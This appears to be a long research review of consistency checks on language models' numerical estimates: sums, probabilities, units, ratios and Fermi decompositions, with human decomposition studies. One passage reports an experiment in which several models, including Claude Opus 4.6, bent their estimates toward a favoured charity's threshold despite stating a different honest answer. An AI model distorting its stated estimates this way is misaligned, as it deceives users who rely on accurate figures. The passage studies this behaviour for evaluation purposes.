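A tester can't remove the problem with a fixed correction, because the sign of the gap depends on the distributions. Suppose each of two factories independently has a 4% chance of one fire next year. The 95th percentile of the number of fires is 0 for each factory. But the chance of at least one fire across both is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the total is 1, which is more than the sum of the parts. Every quantile adds up if the parts always rise and fall together, and Hu and Kang note that for continuous distributions this is the only case where all quantiles add up.

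The practical rule is to ask for the mean, in the same words, for the whole and for every part. "The average of all the values you consider possible, weighted by how likely each is" is clumsier than "your best guess", but a best guess could be a median or the single most likely value. A language model may not give a mean even when asked for one. If it gives medians instead, skewed parts like those in the example will add up to less than the estimate for the whole. A shortfall of 20% may then result from the use of medians rather than from inconsistent estimates, but an excess is harder to explain.

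The rule also works only for sums, not for ratios such as the unemployment rate. Suppose a region is equally likely to have 10 unemployed people in a labour force of 100 or 40 in a labour force of 200. The mean unemployment rate is 15%, but the mean counts are 25 and 150, which imply a rate of 16.7%.

### Why people's parts exceed their wholes

When people estimate parts and wholes separately, their estimates for the parts tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Psychologists call this subadditivity. Most of the evidence concerns probabilities. For example, the probabilities people give for death from heart disease, from cancer and from other natural causes might add up to more than the probability they give for death from natural causes.

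Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose in *Support Theory* that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Spelling out the components of an event, which they call unpacking, raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it. When there are only two possibilities, however, the two judged probabilities sum to 1.

They also found that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events*, a study of how often people report that things have happened to them, still found subadditivity in such counts. It occurred even when the parts covered only some of the whole, so a missing category could not have been the cause, because that should have made the sum too small.

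Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer a different explanation, in which the excess comes from random noise. In their model, a person estimates an event's probability by counting how many remembered episodes contain it, and misreads each episode with a small probability d. If the event occurs in a proportion p of the episodes, the average estimate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d − 2dp.

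Noise pulls estimates towards 50%. A rare event has few real instances to overlook and many non-instances to mistake for instances, so noise raises its estimate on average. If the chance of misreading each case is d = 0.1, a 20% event gets an average estimate of 26%, and a 60% event gets 58%. If three mutually exclusive 20% events make up the 60% event, their estimates sum to 78%, 20 points more than the estimate for the whole. In general, the estimates for n parts sum to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole, on average.

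The same formula explains why the estimated probabilities of two complementary events sum to 1. The noise raises one estimate by as much as it lowers the other. Costello and Watts point out that Tversky and Koehler's unpacking mechanism doesn't produce this result, so support theory needs a separate assumption for it.

The noise account also makes a prediction that unpacking gives no reason to expect. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires

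P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Each estimate contains one d. Two estimates are added and two subtracted, so the noise should cancel and the average should be zero, even though all four estimates are biased. The average should be d if an expression has one more added estimate than subtracted, and 2d if it has two more. These averages should not depend on what the events are.

Costello and Watts tested this with questions about Irish weather. In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events, such as "cloudy" and "cold". The balanced expression averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. Yet in 49% of cases people rated a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its components, although a combination can't be more likely than any of its components.

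The second experiment, with 66 people and nine pairs, gave less clear results. The same expression averaged −3.9, and another balanced one averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts pool the two and report an average of −0.01, which makes the result look better than it is because the opposite errors cancel. Their results for unbalanced expressions are more convincing. Four expressions with one surplus estimate had similar positive averages, and two expressions with two surplus estimates had averages about twice as large.

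About half of the participants in each experiment answered with a number of days out of 100, which is still a share of a known total. The formula doesn't apply directly to a quantity like a country's coffee consumption, which has no such upper limit. But if an estimator tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, its estimates of the parts of an amount would add up to too much for a similar reason.

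### Probability identities in language models

Language models from 2023 showed the same pattern as people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of the open-weight model Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about political and social developments by that year. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A".

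Eight expressions combine the models' answers, and each should equal zero. Some check additivity. For example, "rainy and cold" and "rainy and not cold" together make up "rainy", so their probabilities must sum to that of "rainy". The deviations from zero depended on the balance of added and subtracted terms, as they do in people, and became larger as the surplus of added terms grew. The larger model in each family deviated less than the smaller one, but none was fully coherent.

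Zhu and Griffiths note that a respondent who answers 50% to every question would also produce this pattern. Their answers for "rainy and cold" and "rainy and not cold" would sum to 100%, against 50% for "rainy". The deviations therefore show that the models' answers lean towards a middle value, but not why.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, which psychologists developed for human judgments. It assumes that a person mentally draws N samples of whether an event happens and combines them with a prior, an initial expectation that favours no particular side. If β is the strength of the prior and θ the underlying probability, the average judgment is

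(N/(N + 2β)) · θ + β/(N + 2β).

With few samples, the prior dominates and judgments stay near 50%, but they approach θ as the number of samples grows. For eight samples and β = 1, the average judgment for an event with a probability of 20% is 26%, the same as in the noise account with d = 0.1. The two formulas are identical when d = β/(N + 2β), so average deviations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

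Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't decide between the two. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, under certain assumptions, training a model to predict the next word is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about the process that generated the text. One assumption is that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which they concede may not hold for individual words. The link to Bayesian inference is therefore a conjecture about why the models behave this way.

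Newer models do much better on the simplest identities. In the single-author preprint *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models from that year, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models received short sets of records, such as a pump's inspection log, and gave the probability of each possible fault in separate sessions. Across checks of this kind, each model's probabilities typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. However, most of the checks involved only two possibilities, and the kind of noise Costello and Watts describe would cancel on average in those cases.

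Potash also tested a weighted form of addition, the law of total probability. The probability that the pump will fail must equal the sum, over all possible faults, of the probability of the fault times the probability of failure given that fault. Direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within about 2 percentage points of this sum on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger discrepancies, which remained when Potash reworded the questions. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than their parts implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower. A general tendency for parts to exceed wholes, like the one in the 2023 models, would have pushed all three in the same direction.

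### Counts, amounts and budgets

Direct tests of whether language models' estimates of counts, amounts or budgets add up seem to be scarce. The closest is *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, a July 2026 preprint by Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues. They split a population in two, split each half again, and so on, and asked frontier models for an estimate for each subgroup. They then combined these estimates, weighted by subgroup size, and compared the result with the models' estimates for the whole population.

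The direct and combined estimates often disagreed. In a detailed study in which models answered as members of particular groups, the combined estimates were often closer to data from real people. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about subgroups that their estimates for the whole don't reliably reflect. But this tests weighted averages, and a model could get every group's average right while being badly wrong about the total number of people or amount of money.

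Results on probabilities can't replace tests on amounts either. A full set of probabilities must sum to 1, which is known in advance, whereas a budget total is itself an estimate and can be wrong by any factor. A probability also can't be off by much in absolute terms, while an amount may be uncertain by an order of magnitude, which is when the difference between means and medians matters most. Even if a model's probabilities for two or three possible faults in a pump sum correctly, that is little evidence of whether its figures for housing, health care and defence would match its figure for total public spending.

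A simple, direct test would ask for a country's annual electricity use in one session and its use by sector in others, with "all other uses" as the last category. Repeating this with two, four and eight parts would help separate the explanations. If the model reports medians of skewed quantities, the sum of the parts should fall further short of the whole as the number of parts grows. If it overestimates small quantities, or if unpacking affects it as it affects people, the sum should exceed the whole by a growing amount. These effects could offset each other, so the tester would also need to ask explicitly for means in one version and medians in another.

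## Ratios, rates and units

A model whose estimates are all ten times too large passes every check on order and addition, but it can fail a check that multiplies two estimates together. In the coffee example, suppose the tester asks for the country's population instead of supplying it, and the model's answers are all ten times too large: 600 million people, five litres per person per day and 120 billion litres a year. The first two numbers imply 1.1 trillion litres a year, about nine times the third. Multiplying the first two estimates makes the implied total 100 times too large, while the model's own total is only ten times too large.

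Multiplication checks miss other distortions. A model that squared every number would pass, because the square of a product is the product of the squares. Changing the units would expose the error. The model would estimate the length of a 2-kilometre road as 4 kilometres, but when asked for metres it would answer 4 million, which is 4,000 kilometres. A milder distortion that pulled estimates towards middling numbers would also affect them differently in different units. None of these checks catches errors that cancel, such as a population estimate ten times too large and an estimate of consumption per person ten times too small.

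### Four identities

Let a and b be a model's estimates of two quantities, A and B, and let r(A, B) be its answer when asked how many times as large A is as B. The table gives the main relations, with invented examples of answers that break them.

| Check | Requirement | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ratio | r(A, B) = a/b | The Danube is 3,000 km long, the Rhine is 1,200 km long, and the Danube is four times as long as the Rhine |
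| Composition | r(A, B) × r(B, C) = r(A, C) | A is twice B, B is twice C, and A is twice C |
| Rate and total | daily rate × 365 = yearly total | 25 million litres a day and 12 billion litres a year |
| Unit invariance | answer in miles × 1.609 = answer in km | 300 miles and 600 km |

As before, a violation sets a lower bound on the error. If the two sides differ by a factor of k and the relation contains m estimates, at least one estimate must be off by a factor of k^(1/m) or more, because m smaller errors multiplied together couldn't reach k. The two river lengths imply a ratio of 2.5 and the model's estimate of the ratio was 4, so k is 1.6. With three estimates, at least one is off by a factor of about 1.17 or more.

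Composition is a stricter test than transitivity. A model might answer "twice as large" whenever it judges one thing to be larger than another, as in the second row of the table. Its ranking contains no cycle, but its first two answers imply that A is four times as large as C, not twice. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which uses language models to compare the importance of grading criteria, points out this problem for judgments that all use the same ratio. If the ratios compose, a single set of sizes can reproduce them all, but so can the same sizes multiplied by ten. Composition therefore tests relative sizes but not absolute scale.

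To check a daily rate against a yearly total, a tester has to ask for the average over all days. A shop that opens six days a week and sells 100 loaves on a typical day sells about 31,300 a year, not 36,500. Currency conversions need a date and an exchange rate. A tester can convert temperatures between Celsius and Fahrenheit and compare the results, but shouldn't treat their ratios as meaningful, because 20 is twice 10 in Celsius while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

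Multiplying an uncertain quantity by a known constant scales its mean and median equally, so the difference between them doesn't complicate the check as it does with addition. For example, both the mean and the median of an uncertain distance are 1.609 times as large in kilometres as in miles. If a model reports the same kind of number both times, skewed uncertainty can't explain a mismatch.

Medians are usually a better choice than means for a ratio between two uncertain quantities. For the two lognormal parts in the addition example, the median of their ratio is 1, which is also the ratio of their medians. The mean of their ratio is e, or about 2.7, even though their means are equal. The mean of the inverse ratio is also about 2.7, so an estimator that correctly reported means would put each quantity at about 2.7 times the other.

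Separate sessions matter here as much as they did for coffee. In *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a language model generated artificial measurements of voltage and current, whose ratio should equal the resistance. Real measurements deviated from this relation by about 0.006 ohms because sensors are noisy, but the generated ones deviated by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is within a computer's rounding error. The paper concludes that the model produced one series and calculated the other from it. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that either series was realistic.

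### Matching units with the wrong number

Unit invariance is a property of answers, while dimensional consistency is a property of formulas. A formula is dimensionally consistent if its units combine to give the unit of the quantity it is supposed to calculate. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) gives the example of buoyancy, where the upward force is the density of the fluid times gravitational acceleration times the displaced volume. The units are

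kg/m³ × m/s² × m³ = kg·m/s²

which is the unit of force, the newton. In the coffee example, people × litres per person per day × days per year gives litres per year. If a model left out the 365 days, the result would be in litres per day, and a dimensional check would catch the mistake.

But a dimensional check can't detect a wrong quantity with the right units. If the coffee formula uses five litres per person instead of half a litre, the result is ten times as large and the units still match. *Sensemaking of physics equations* notes that the check also misses errors in pure numbers such as 4π. For example, πr² and 4πr² are both areas, but only 4πr² is the surface area of a sphere. Dimensional consistency is therefore necessary for a correct formula, but far from sufficient for a correct estimate.

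*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) records both kinds of mistake in physics simulations that language models helped build. In one case, Claude inverted a molar mass (the mass of a standard number of atoms) in a density formula. This produced the wrong units, so a dimensional check can find the error. Claude also took carbon's molar mass to be 12 kilograms per mole instead of 0.012. The unit was right for a molar mass, but the result was off by a factor of about 1,000.

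In another simulation, a GPT model set the speed of a gas entering a tube at 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the error persisted for thirteen prompts. The units were correct there too, but the speed must equal the volume of gas flowing per second divided by the tube's cross-sectional area, and checking this would have exposed the error immediately.

### Exact problems in different notations

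*NUMCoT* (2024) describes earlier work that found pretrained models weak at basic skills such as converting units and comparing measurements. A single-author preprint from September 2026 reports the most controlled test so far of whether models keep a quantity fixed when its notation changes. The models calculate from given inputs, so the test doesn't show whether they can estimate the quantity correctly.

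Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, generated 3,600 word problems with exact answers, such as the total length of several equal boards. He then restated the inputs in five ways: as fractions instead of decimals, in scientific notation, as percentages, in number words, and in smaller units, such as centimetres instead of metres. He made 1,000 restated prompts of each kind, for a total of 8,600 including the originals. Every prompt called for the answer in the original unit.

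The five systems were Qwen3.5-4B, two versions of Qwen3.5-9B stored at different numerical precisions, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. All are open-weight and ran in compressed form. GPT-OSS ran with low reasoning, and the others had reasoning switched off.

Atta-Duncan calls the original problem and its restatements an orbit. Let z(g) be the model's answer to version g, and y the correct answer. The two main measures are

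- orbit correctness: z(g) = y for every version g
- orbit invariance: z(g) = z(h) for every two versions g and h, with every answer readable

Orbit invariance is a consistency check because it doesn't use y. The table shows the percentage of problems or orbits that met each standard, after Atta-Duncan corrected for differences in answer format.

| System | Original correct | Orbit correct | Orbit invariant | Correct with smaller units |
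|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 69.9 |

Correctness and invariance are almost equal because the models gave the same wrong answer to every version on at most 0.3% of problems. Agreement across versions was therefore a very good sign of correctness, but these problems contain everything needed to solve them, and the models rarely got the original version wrong.

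Mistral Small 4 had by far the most trouble with units. It solved 98% of the 1,000 problems in their original form but 69.9% when they were rewritten with smaller units. Of its 301 wrong answers on the rewritten problems, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the question asks for the total length in metres. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, then gave 3,630 metres as its final answer instead of 36.3.

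Four types of problem used smaller units, and nearly all these power-of-ten errors came from the two that require multiplication. Mistral's accuracy was 44% on repeated lengths and 61% on fractions of a container's capacity, but 98% on adding volumes and 94% on subtracting distances. This pattern suggests that it often calculated in the smaller unit and didn't convert the result, although Atta-Duncan notes that the answers aren't enough to tell what happened inside the model. Mistral also wrote down little working, as its typical response to these prompts was only 11 tokens long, compared with 53 to 205 for the other systems.

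On a base-10 logarithmic scale, such errors produce gaps of exactly 1, 2 or 3. A tester who finds many whole-number gaps between estimates in metric units should check for conversion errors before concluding that the model is unsure of the quantity.

### Apparent errors from the answer parser

In the original scoring, scientific notation appeared to hurt performance much more than units did. The five systems appeared to solve between 0.5% and 35% of the problems whose inputs used it. But the parser, the software that read the answers, accepted "1.494e4" and rejected "1.494 x 10^4". The prompt had specified a number and a unit, but not which notation to use.

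When Atta-Duncan converted the rejected notation and ran the parser again, accuracy rose to between 89% and 99.6%. Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.5% to 99.6%. Many of the larger Qwen model's remaining failures were responses that had reached the length limit. The conversion did not fix Mistral's unit errors, because answers such as "3630 meters" were already readable but had the wrong value or unit.

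*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with physical constants. An automatic verifier seemed to raise models' accuracy from 84% to 99%. When the researchers inspected each flagged constant, about 23 of the 29 "errors" were correct values from which the parser had dropped the exponent. The verifier had only prompted the models to rewrite these values in a form the parser could read. But some errors were real. Qwen3-235B left out a factor of 10⁻⁸ in one constant, and another value was off by a factor of 1,000 because of its unit.

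A dropped exponent and a failed unit conversion can look identical in a table of results, since both are wrong by a power of ten. Anyone running a unit check needs to read some of the raw responses to tell the two errors apart.

### Disagreement as a warning

If different notations can lead to different answers, their disagreement might help flag errors when no answer key is available. Atta-Duncan tested this on 120 of the problems. For each problem, he formed three sets of three answers, one by repeating the original prompt, one by rewording it while keeping the numbers, and one by changing the notation or unit. If at least two answers in a set agreed, he took that answer as the set's result.

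Across all systems and two sampling settings combined, changing the notation led to some disagreement in 122 of 1,200 cases, compared with 15 for rewording. The chosen answer was wrong in only one of those 122 cases, so the other 121 were false alarms. All unanimous answers were correct with either method, so changing the notation revealed no errors that rewording missed.

The false alarms were real violations, but the majority answer was still right. The test left little room for improvement because the final answers contained almost no errors. It also excluded the problems with scientific notation. The results don't support the idea that changing notation flags errors better than rewording, but they don't establish that the two are equally good. They also don't show how either would work for estimates, where errors are far more common.

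### Real-world facts in unfamiliar units

Changing the unit reduces accuracy much more when models must recall a fact as well as convert it. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open-weight models for GDP per person in 148 countries, food prices, and distances between cities. They requested the same facts in 112 currencies, ten units of weight and ten units of length, including rarely used ones such as the Thai wa.

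They first let the models choose the unit. The models gave GDP in US dollars 80% of the time, and food prices per pound for the United States and per kilogram elsewhere. Bui and colleagues then compared accuracy in these default units with accuracy in the others. If p is a model's answer and y the true value in the same unit, the score is

score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|p − y|/y, 1))

so 100 is perfect, and any answer off by 100% or more counts as zero. (Unlike a logarithmic score, this gives 50 points for half the true value and none for double.)

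Bui and colleagues found that the default unit gave the best score in 28 of 35 combinations of model and data set. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but 29 on the same prices per pound. The three largest models averaged 75 on GDP in dollars but about 21 in other currencies, a drop of 72%. Changes in exchange rates during the year weren't the cause, because the researchers used whichever monthly rate favoured the model. The language of the prompt wasn't the cause either. When asked in Korean, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower in Korean won than in dollars.

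Bui and colleagues measured accuracy in each unit, not agreement between units, but their scores imply a minimum amount of disagreement. Let p and q be two answers about the same item, converted to the same unit. Then

| |p − y|/y − |q − y|/y | ≤ |p − q|/y

because the errors of two answers can't differ by more than the answers themselves. Capping the errors at 100% can only make the left side smaller. Llama's 28-point difference on food prices therefore means that, after conversion, its answers per kilogram and per pound differed by at least 28% of the true price on average.

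Answering in an unfamiliar unit takes three steps: recalling the fact in the usual unit, recalling the conversion factor, and multiplying. When Bui and colleagues led the largest models through these steps or asked them to explain before answering, the loss in other currencies shrank from 72% to almost nothing. For weights and lengths, a loss of 4% to 9% remained. The smaller models still lost 14% to 50% when they explained first. Most of the larger models' inconsistency seems to come from converting without writing down the steps, rather than from separate beliefs about GDP in each currency.

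When the models in the study explained their currency conversions, they started from dollars 91% of the time. A model that always recalls the same dollar figure and converts it correctly will pass a unit check in every currency, even if the figure is badly wrong. Asking in separate sessions doesn't prevent this, because the model can repeat the same recall and conversion in each. The study's models date from 2024, and newer ones that reason before answering probably have smaller gaps between currencies, partly because they convert from a recalled figure in this way.

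### Comparing quantities in different units

Models can also go wrong when the question supplies both quantities and asks only which is larger. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. They used Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately. The difficulty of a comparison depends on what they call the quantity margin. For numbers r₁ and r₂ with units of size s₁ and s₂, it is

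margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂.

The margin is the difference in orders of magnitude between the two quantities. For 110 cm and 1.2 m it is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04, so the second is slightly longer. Accuracy was high when the margin was large in either direction and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. It also tended to be lower when a question mixed metric and imperial units.

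A model that converted both quantities exactly should not fail when the difference between them is near zero. Sasaki and colleagues propose that the models instead combine two cues, the larger number and the larger unit. For 3 m and 2 cm, both cues point to the first quantity. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number points to the first and the unit to the second, so the answer depends on how the model weighs the two cues.

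To test this, they measured how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other and tried to predict this preference with simple statistical models. For Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, the true margin accounted for 69% of the variation in preferences, and the two cues for 82%. When the quantities differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the true margin accounted for only 2% and the cues for 76%, so the errors were systematic.

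Sasaki and colleagues then identified the parts of the models' internal state that track two cues, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. They replaced each part with its counterpart from another comparison and checked whether the answer changed as the combined cues predicted. It did so more often than when they replaced parts that track the two quantities on a common scale, which is evidence that the models use the cues. But replacing the common-scale parts also worked better than chance, so the models seem to represent converted quantities to some extent too.

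These findings apply to short answers from fairly small models, and step-by-step reasoning might remove many of the errors. The findings still give testers another reason to keep units the same when comparing a model's choice with its numerical estimates.

### Whether ratios compose

Tests of whether ratios compose are hard to find for physical quantities such as lengths or masses. The closest evidence concerns judgments of importance and preference. In *CritLens* (2026), a language model compared the importance of criteria for 20 kinds of decision, in areas such as electronics, travel and health. Of the 117 sets of ratios it produced, 67 met the usual standard, which allows up to a tenth of the inconsistency expected from random comparisons. An algorithm then adjusted the ratios until all 117 sets passed, without using any new information about which criteria matter.

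Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested a related rule on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described a person's preferences and asked how much the price of one flight, apartment or hotel room would have to change for that person to find it as attractive as another. The price change between A and C should equal the change between A and B plus the change between B and C. They averaged 15 answers per question and found statistically significant mismatches in 6% to 69% of 96 comparisons, depending on the model. A perfectly consistent model would show about 5% by chance. Mismatches were more common when they compared the direct answer with the difference between two maximum prices that the model gave separately, occurring in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. These answers concern preferences, and the rule adds dollar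 differences instead of multiplying ratios. Taking logarithms turns the rule for ratios into the same additive rule, but the results don't show that a model's ratios of physical quantities would fail as often.

A direct test would be useful because people and models often estimate by comparison. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to name a similar quantity whose size it is confident about, state the ratio between that quantity and the target, and multiply. The model must give its final estimate before the reference quantity and ratio, so the three numbers might be inconsistent even within one response. A tester could ask for each number in a separate session, then repeat this with a different reference quantity. If using the Rhine and the Nile as references led to very different lengths for the Danube,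 at least one of the ratios or reference lengths must be wrong.

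## Direct estimates against decomposed Fermi estimates

Multiplying a reference length by a ratio is a simple Fermi estimate. The method, which takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, breaks a quantity that is hard to estimate into others that are easier. For example, a country's annual coffee consumption in litres is

inhabitants × share who drink coffee × cups per drinker per day × litres per cup × 365.

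The check compares the result, called the decomposed estimate, with the model's direct estimate. Suppose a model gives the four unknown factors, in separate sessions, as 60 million people, 60%, two cups and 0.15 litres. The product is 3.9 billion litres a year, but the model's direct estimate in the original coffee example was 12 billion. The gap is threefold, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, although none of the four factors looks odd. The four factors and the direct estimate make five estimates, so at least one is off by a factor of at least 3^(1/5), or about 1.25.

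That conclusion requires a formula that holds exactly for the true values, but many Fermi decompositions use formulas that are only approximate. Kalyan and colleagues give the examples of treating a mountain as a cone and counting only Antarctica's ice to estimate all the ice on land.

The formula can also give the wrong total if it uses the wrong average. Suppose one person drinks six espressos of 0.05 litres a day and another drinks one mug of 0.4 litres, for a total of 0.7 litres. They average 3.5 cups each, and the average of their two cup sizes is 0.225 litres, but 2 × 3.5 × 0.225 is about 1.6 litres. The formula gives the right total only with the average size of all seven cups, which is 0.1 litres.

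### Why a written derivation is not a test

When a model shows its working, the factors usually multiply to its answer. This is weak evidence of consistency, as with any joint elicitation. A derivation could support 12 billion litres by assuming that 80% of people drink three cups of 0.23 litres a day, or 3.9 billion just as easily by using the factors above.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) recorded models adjusting factors in this way. They asked models nine estimation questions, such as how many spots all living giraffes have in total. They requested the most accurate estimate but added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median answer without this note.

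In one run, the good cause required an answer below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started with 450 spots per giraffe, which gave 54 million. It then tried 400 spots, which gave 48 million, and 350, which gave about 41 million, before choosing 300, which gave 36 million. Along the way, it described 48 million as its honest answer regardless of the framing. In another run, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed to exceed 16.5 million. It calculated that this required at least 118 spots on each of 140,000 giraffes, judged 118 implausibly low, and chose 190.

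The pattern also appeared in other runs. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers on the favoured side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. A model that ignored the note would be expected to do so 50% of the time. An ordinary question gives a model no such reason to prefer one total, but a model with a first impression of the answer could fit the factors to that impression, and the derivation would look the same.

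For a real test, the tester has to fix the formula in advance, ask for each factor in a separate session without mentioning the target, and multiply the answers. Getting a direct estimate is harder, because a model that reasons before answering may break the problem down on its own. The check can still expose a contradiction in that case, but it compares two decompositions instead of a decomposition and an overall impression.

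### How errors combine in a product

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so their log errors add too. If factor i has a log error of eᵢ, the decomposed estimate has an error of

e = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

If the errors are independent, average zero and each have a standard deviation of s, some of them cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is s√n. If every factor also has the same bias b, the biases add up to nb. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the product is then

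√(ns² + n²b²).

If four factors have independent, unbiased errors with a spread of 0.2 orders of magnitude each (a factor of about 1.6), their product has a spread of 0.2 × √4 = 0.4, or a factor of 2.5. If all four factors were instead too high by 0.2, the product would be too high by 0.8, or a factor of more than six. A shared bias does less harm when the formula contains a division. Someone who overestimates a country's population and its average household size by the same factor still gets the right number of households.

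The decomposed estimate is better only if the factors are sufficiently easier to estimate than the target. With n independent and equally uncertain factors, the spread of each factor, s, must be below d/√n, where d is the spread of the direct estimate. With four factors, each must be less than half as uncertain as the target on the log scale. A decomposition with a total spread of 0.4 is worse than a model's direct estimates if those are typically within a factor of two (d = 0.3), but much better if they are typically off by a factor of ten (d = 1).

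One poorly estimated factor can cancel the benefit of decomposition. If three factors each have a spread of 0.1 and a fourth has a spread of 0.6, the product has a spread of 0.62. Nearly all of that comes from the fourth factor, so splitting the other three further would barely reduce it.

The same arithmetic gives the expected size of the gap between the two estimates. If their errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of √(d² + ns²), or 0.57 when each route has a standard deviation of 0.4. A threefold gap is 0.48, less than one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, gaps of threefold or more occur in about 40% of cases, and gaps of tenfold or more in about 8%. Even if the direct estimate were always exactly right, the decomposition would miss by a factor of three or more in about 23% of cases.

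The threefold gap between the coffee estimates is therefore a contradiction, but ordinary uncertainty about the four factors is enough to explain it. A much smaller gap wouldn't rule out an error shared by both estimates, such as a wrong population figure.

### Multiplying medians or means

As with sums, some gaps come from the kind of number the model reports. If the uncertainty about each factor is lognormal and the factors are independent, the median of the product equals the product of the medians. This also holds for correlated factors if their logarithms are jointly normal. For other distributions, the two values can be far apart. Suppose each of two independent factors is 1 with a probability of 60% and 10 otherwise. Both medians are 1, so their product is 1, but the product of the factors is at least 10 in 64% of cases, and its median is 10.

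If factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, whatever the shape of their distributions. If high values of one factor tend to go with high values of another, the mean of their product is larger than the product of their means. As with ratios, medians are usually better for a formula that only multiplies and divides, while means are better for one that also adds products.

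Mixing medians and means creates a gap even when every estimate is sensible. For the four factors with a spread of 0.2, the mean of the product is about 1.5 times its median, so a model that reported medians for the factors and a mean for the total would appear inconsistent by that amount.

### Experiments with people

Psychologists and forecasters tested decomposition on people decades before anyone tried it on language models. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five problems. Within each class, they randomly assigned about half the students to answer directly and gave the rest component questions. For example, the components for estimating the number of Polaroid colour films used in the United States included the population, family size, the share of families with cameras and the share of those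 cameras that were Polaroids.

The error factor used to measure accuracy is the estimate divided by the true value, or the true value divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. For each problem, the table shows the range of median error factors across the groups that answered it.

| Quantity | True value | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families, 1970 | 57 million | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
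| High-school dropouts, 1969 | 2.7 million | 5.3–5.9 | 2.2–6.0 |
| Polaroid colour films, 1970 | 51 million | 5.1–21 | 2.1–7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced, 1969 | 1.8 billion | 9.0–103 | 2.1–7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 351–831 | 148–185 |

Decomposed estimates were significantly better than direct ones in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. Decomposition helped most on the problems people found hardest. On tobacco, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones. But decomposition did not make up for a lack of knowledge. Even with the component questions, the typical estimate for the postcards was off by a factor of well over 100.

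In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) examined when the method works. They suspected that it helps mainly with large, unfamiliar numbers, for which people have little intuition. (They mention that the 1975 article had misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and that other papers had repeated the error.) They gave ten problems to 280 people, who again answered either directly or through components. The table shows the geometric means of the error factors.

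| Quantity | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
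| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The last six quantities have seven or more digits, and decomposition improved the estimates for five of them. Among the four smaller quantities, it improved only the estimate for the coin. MacGregor and Armstrong report that decomposition reduced the error for the large quantities "by a factor of 19.78", but this is the median of the differences between the two error factors. Dividing one factor by the other gives a smaller typical improvement. The ratios range from 0.7 for *TV Guide* to 50 for car accidents, and the middle two are 1.7 and 6.6.

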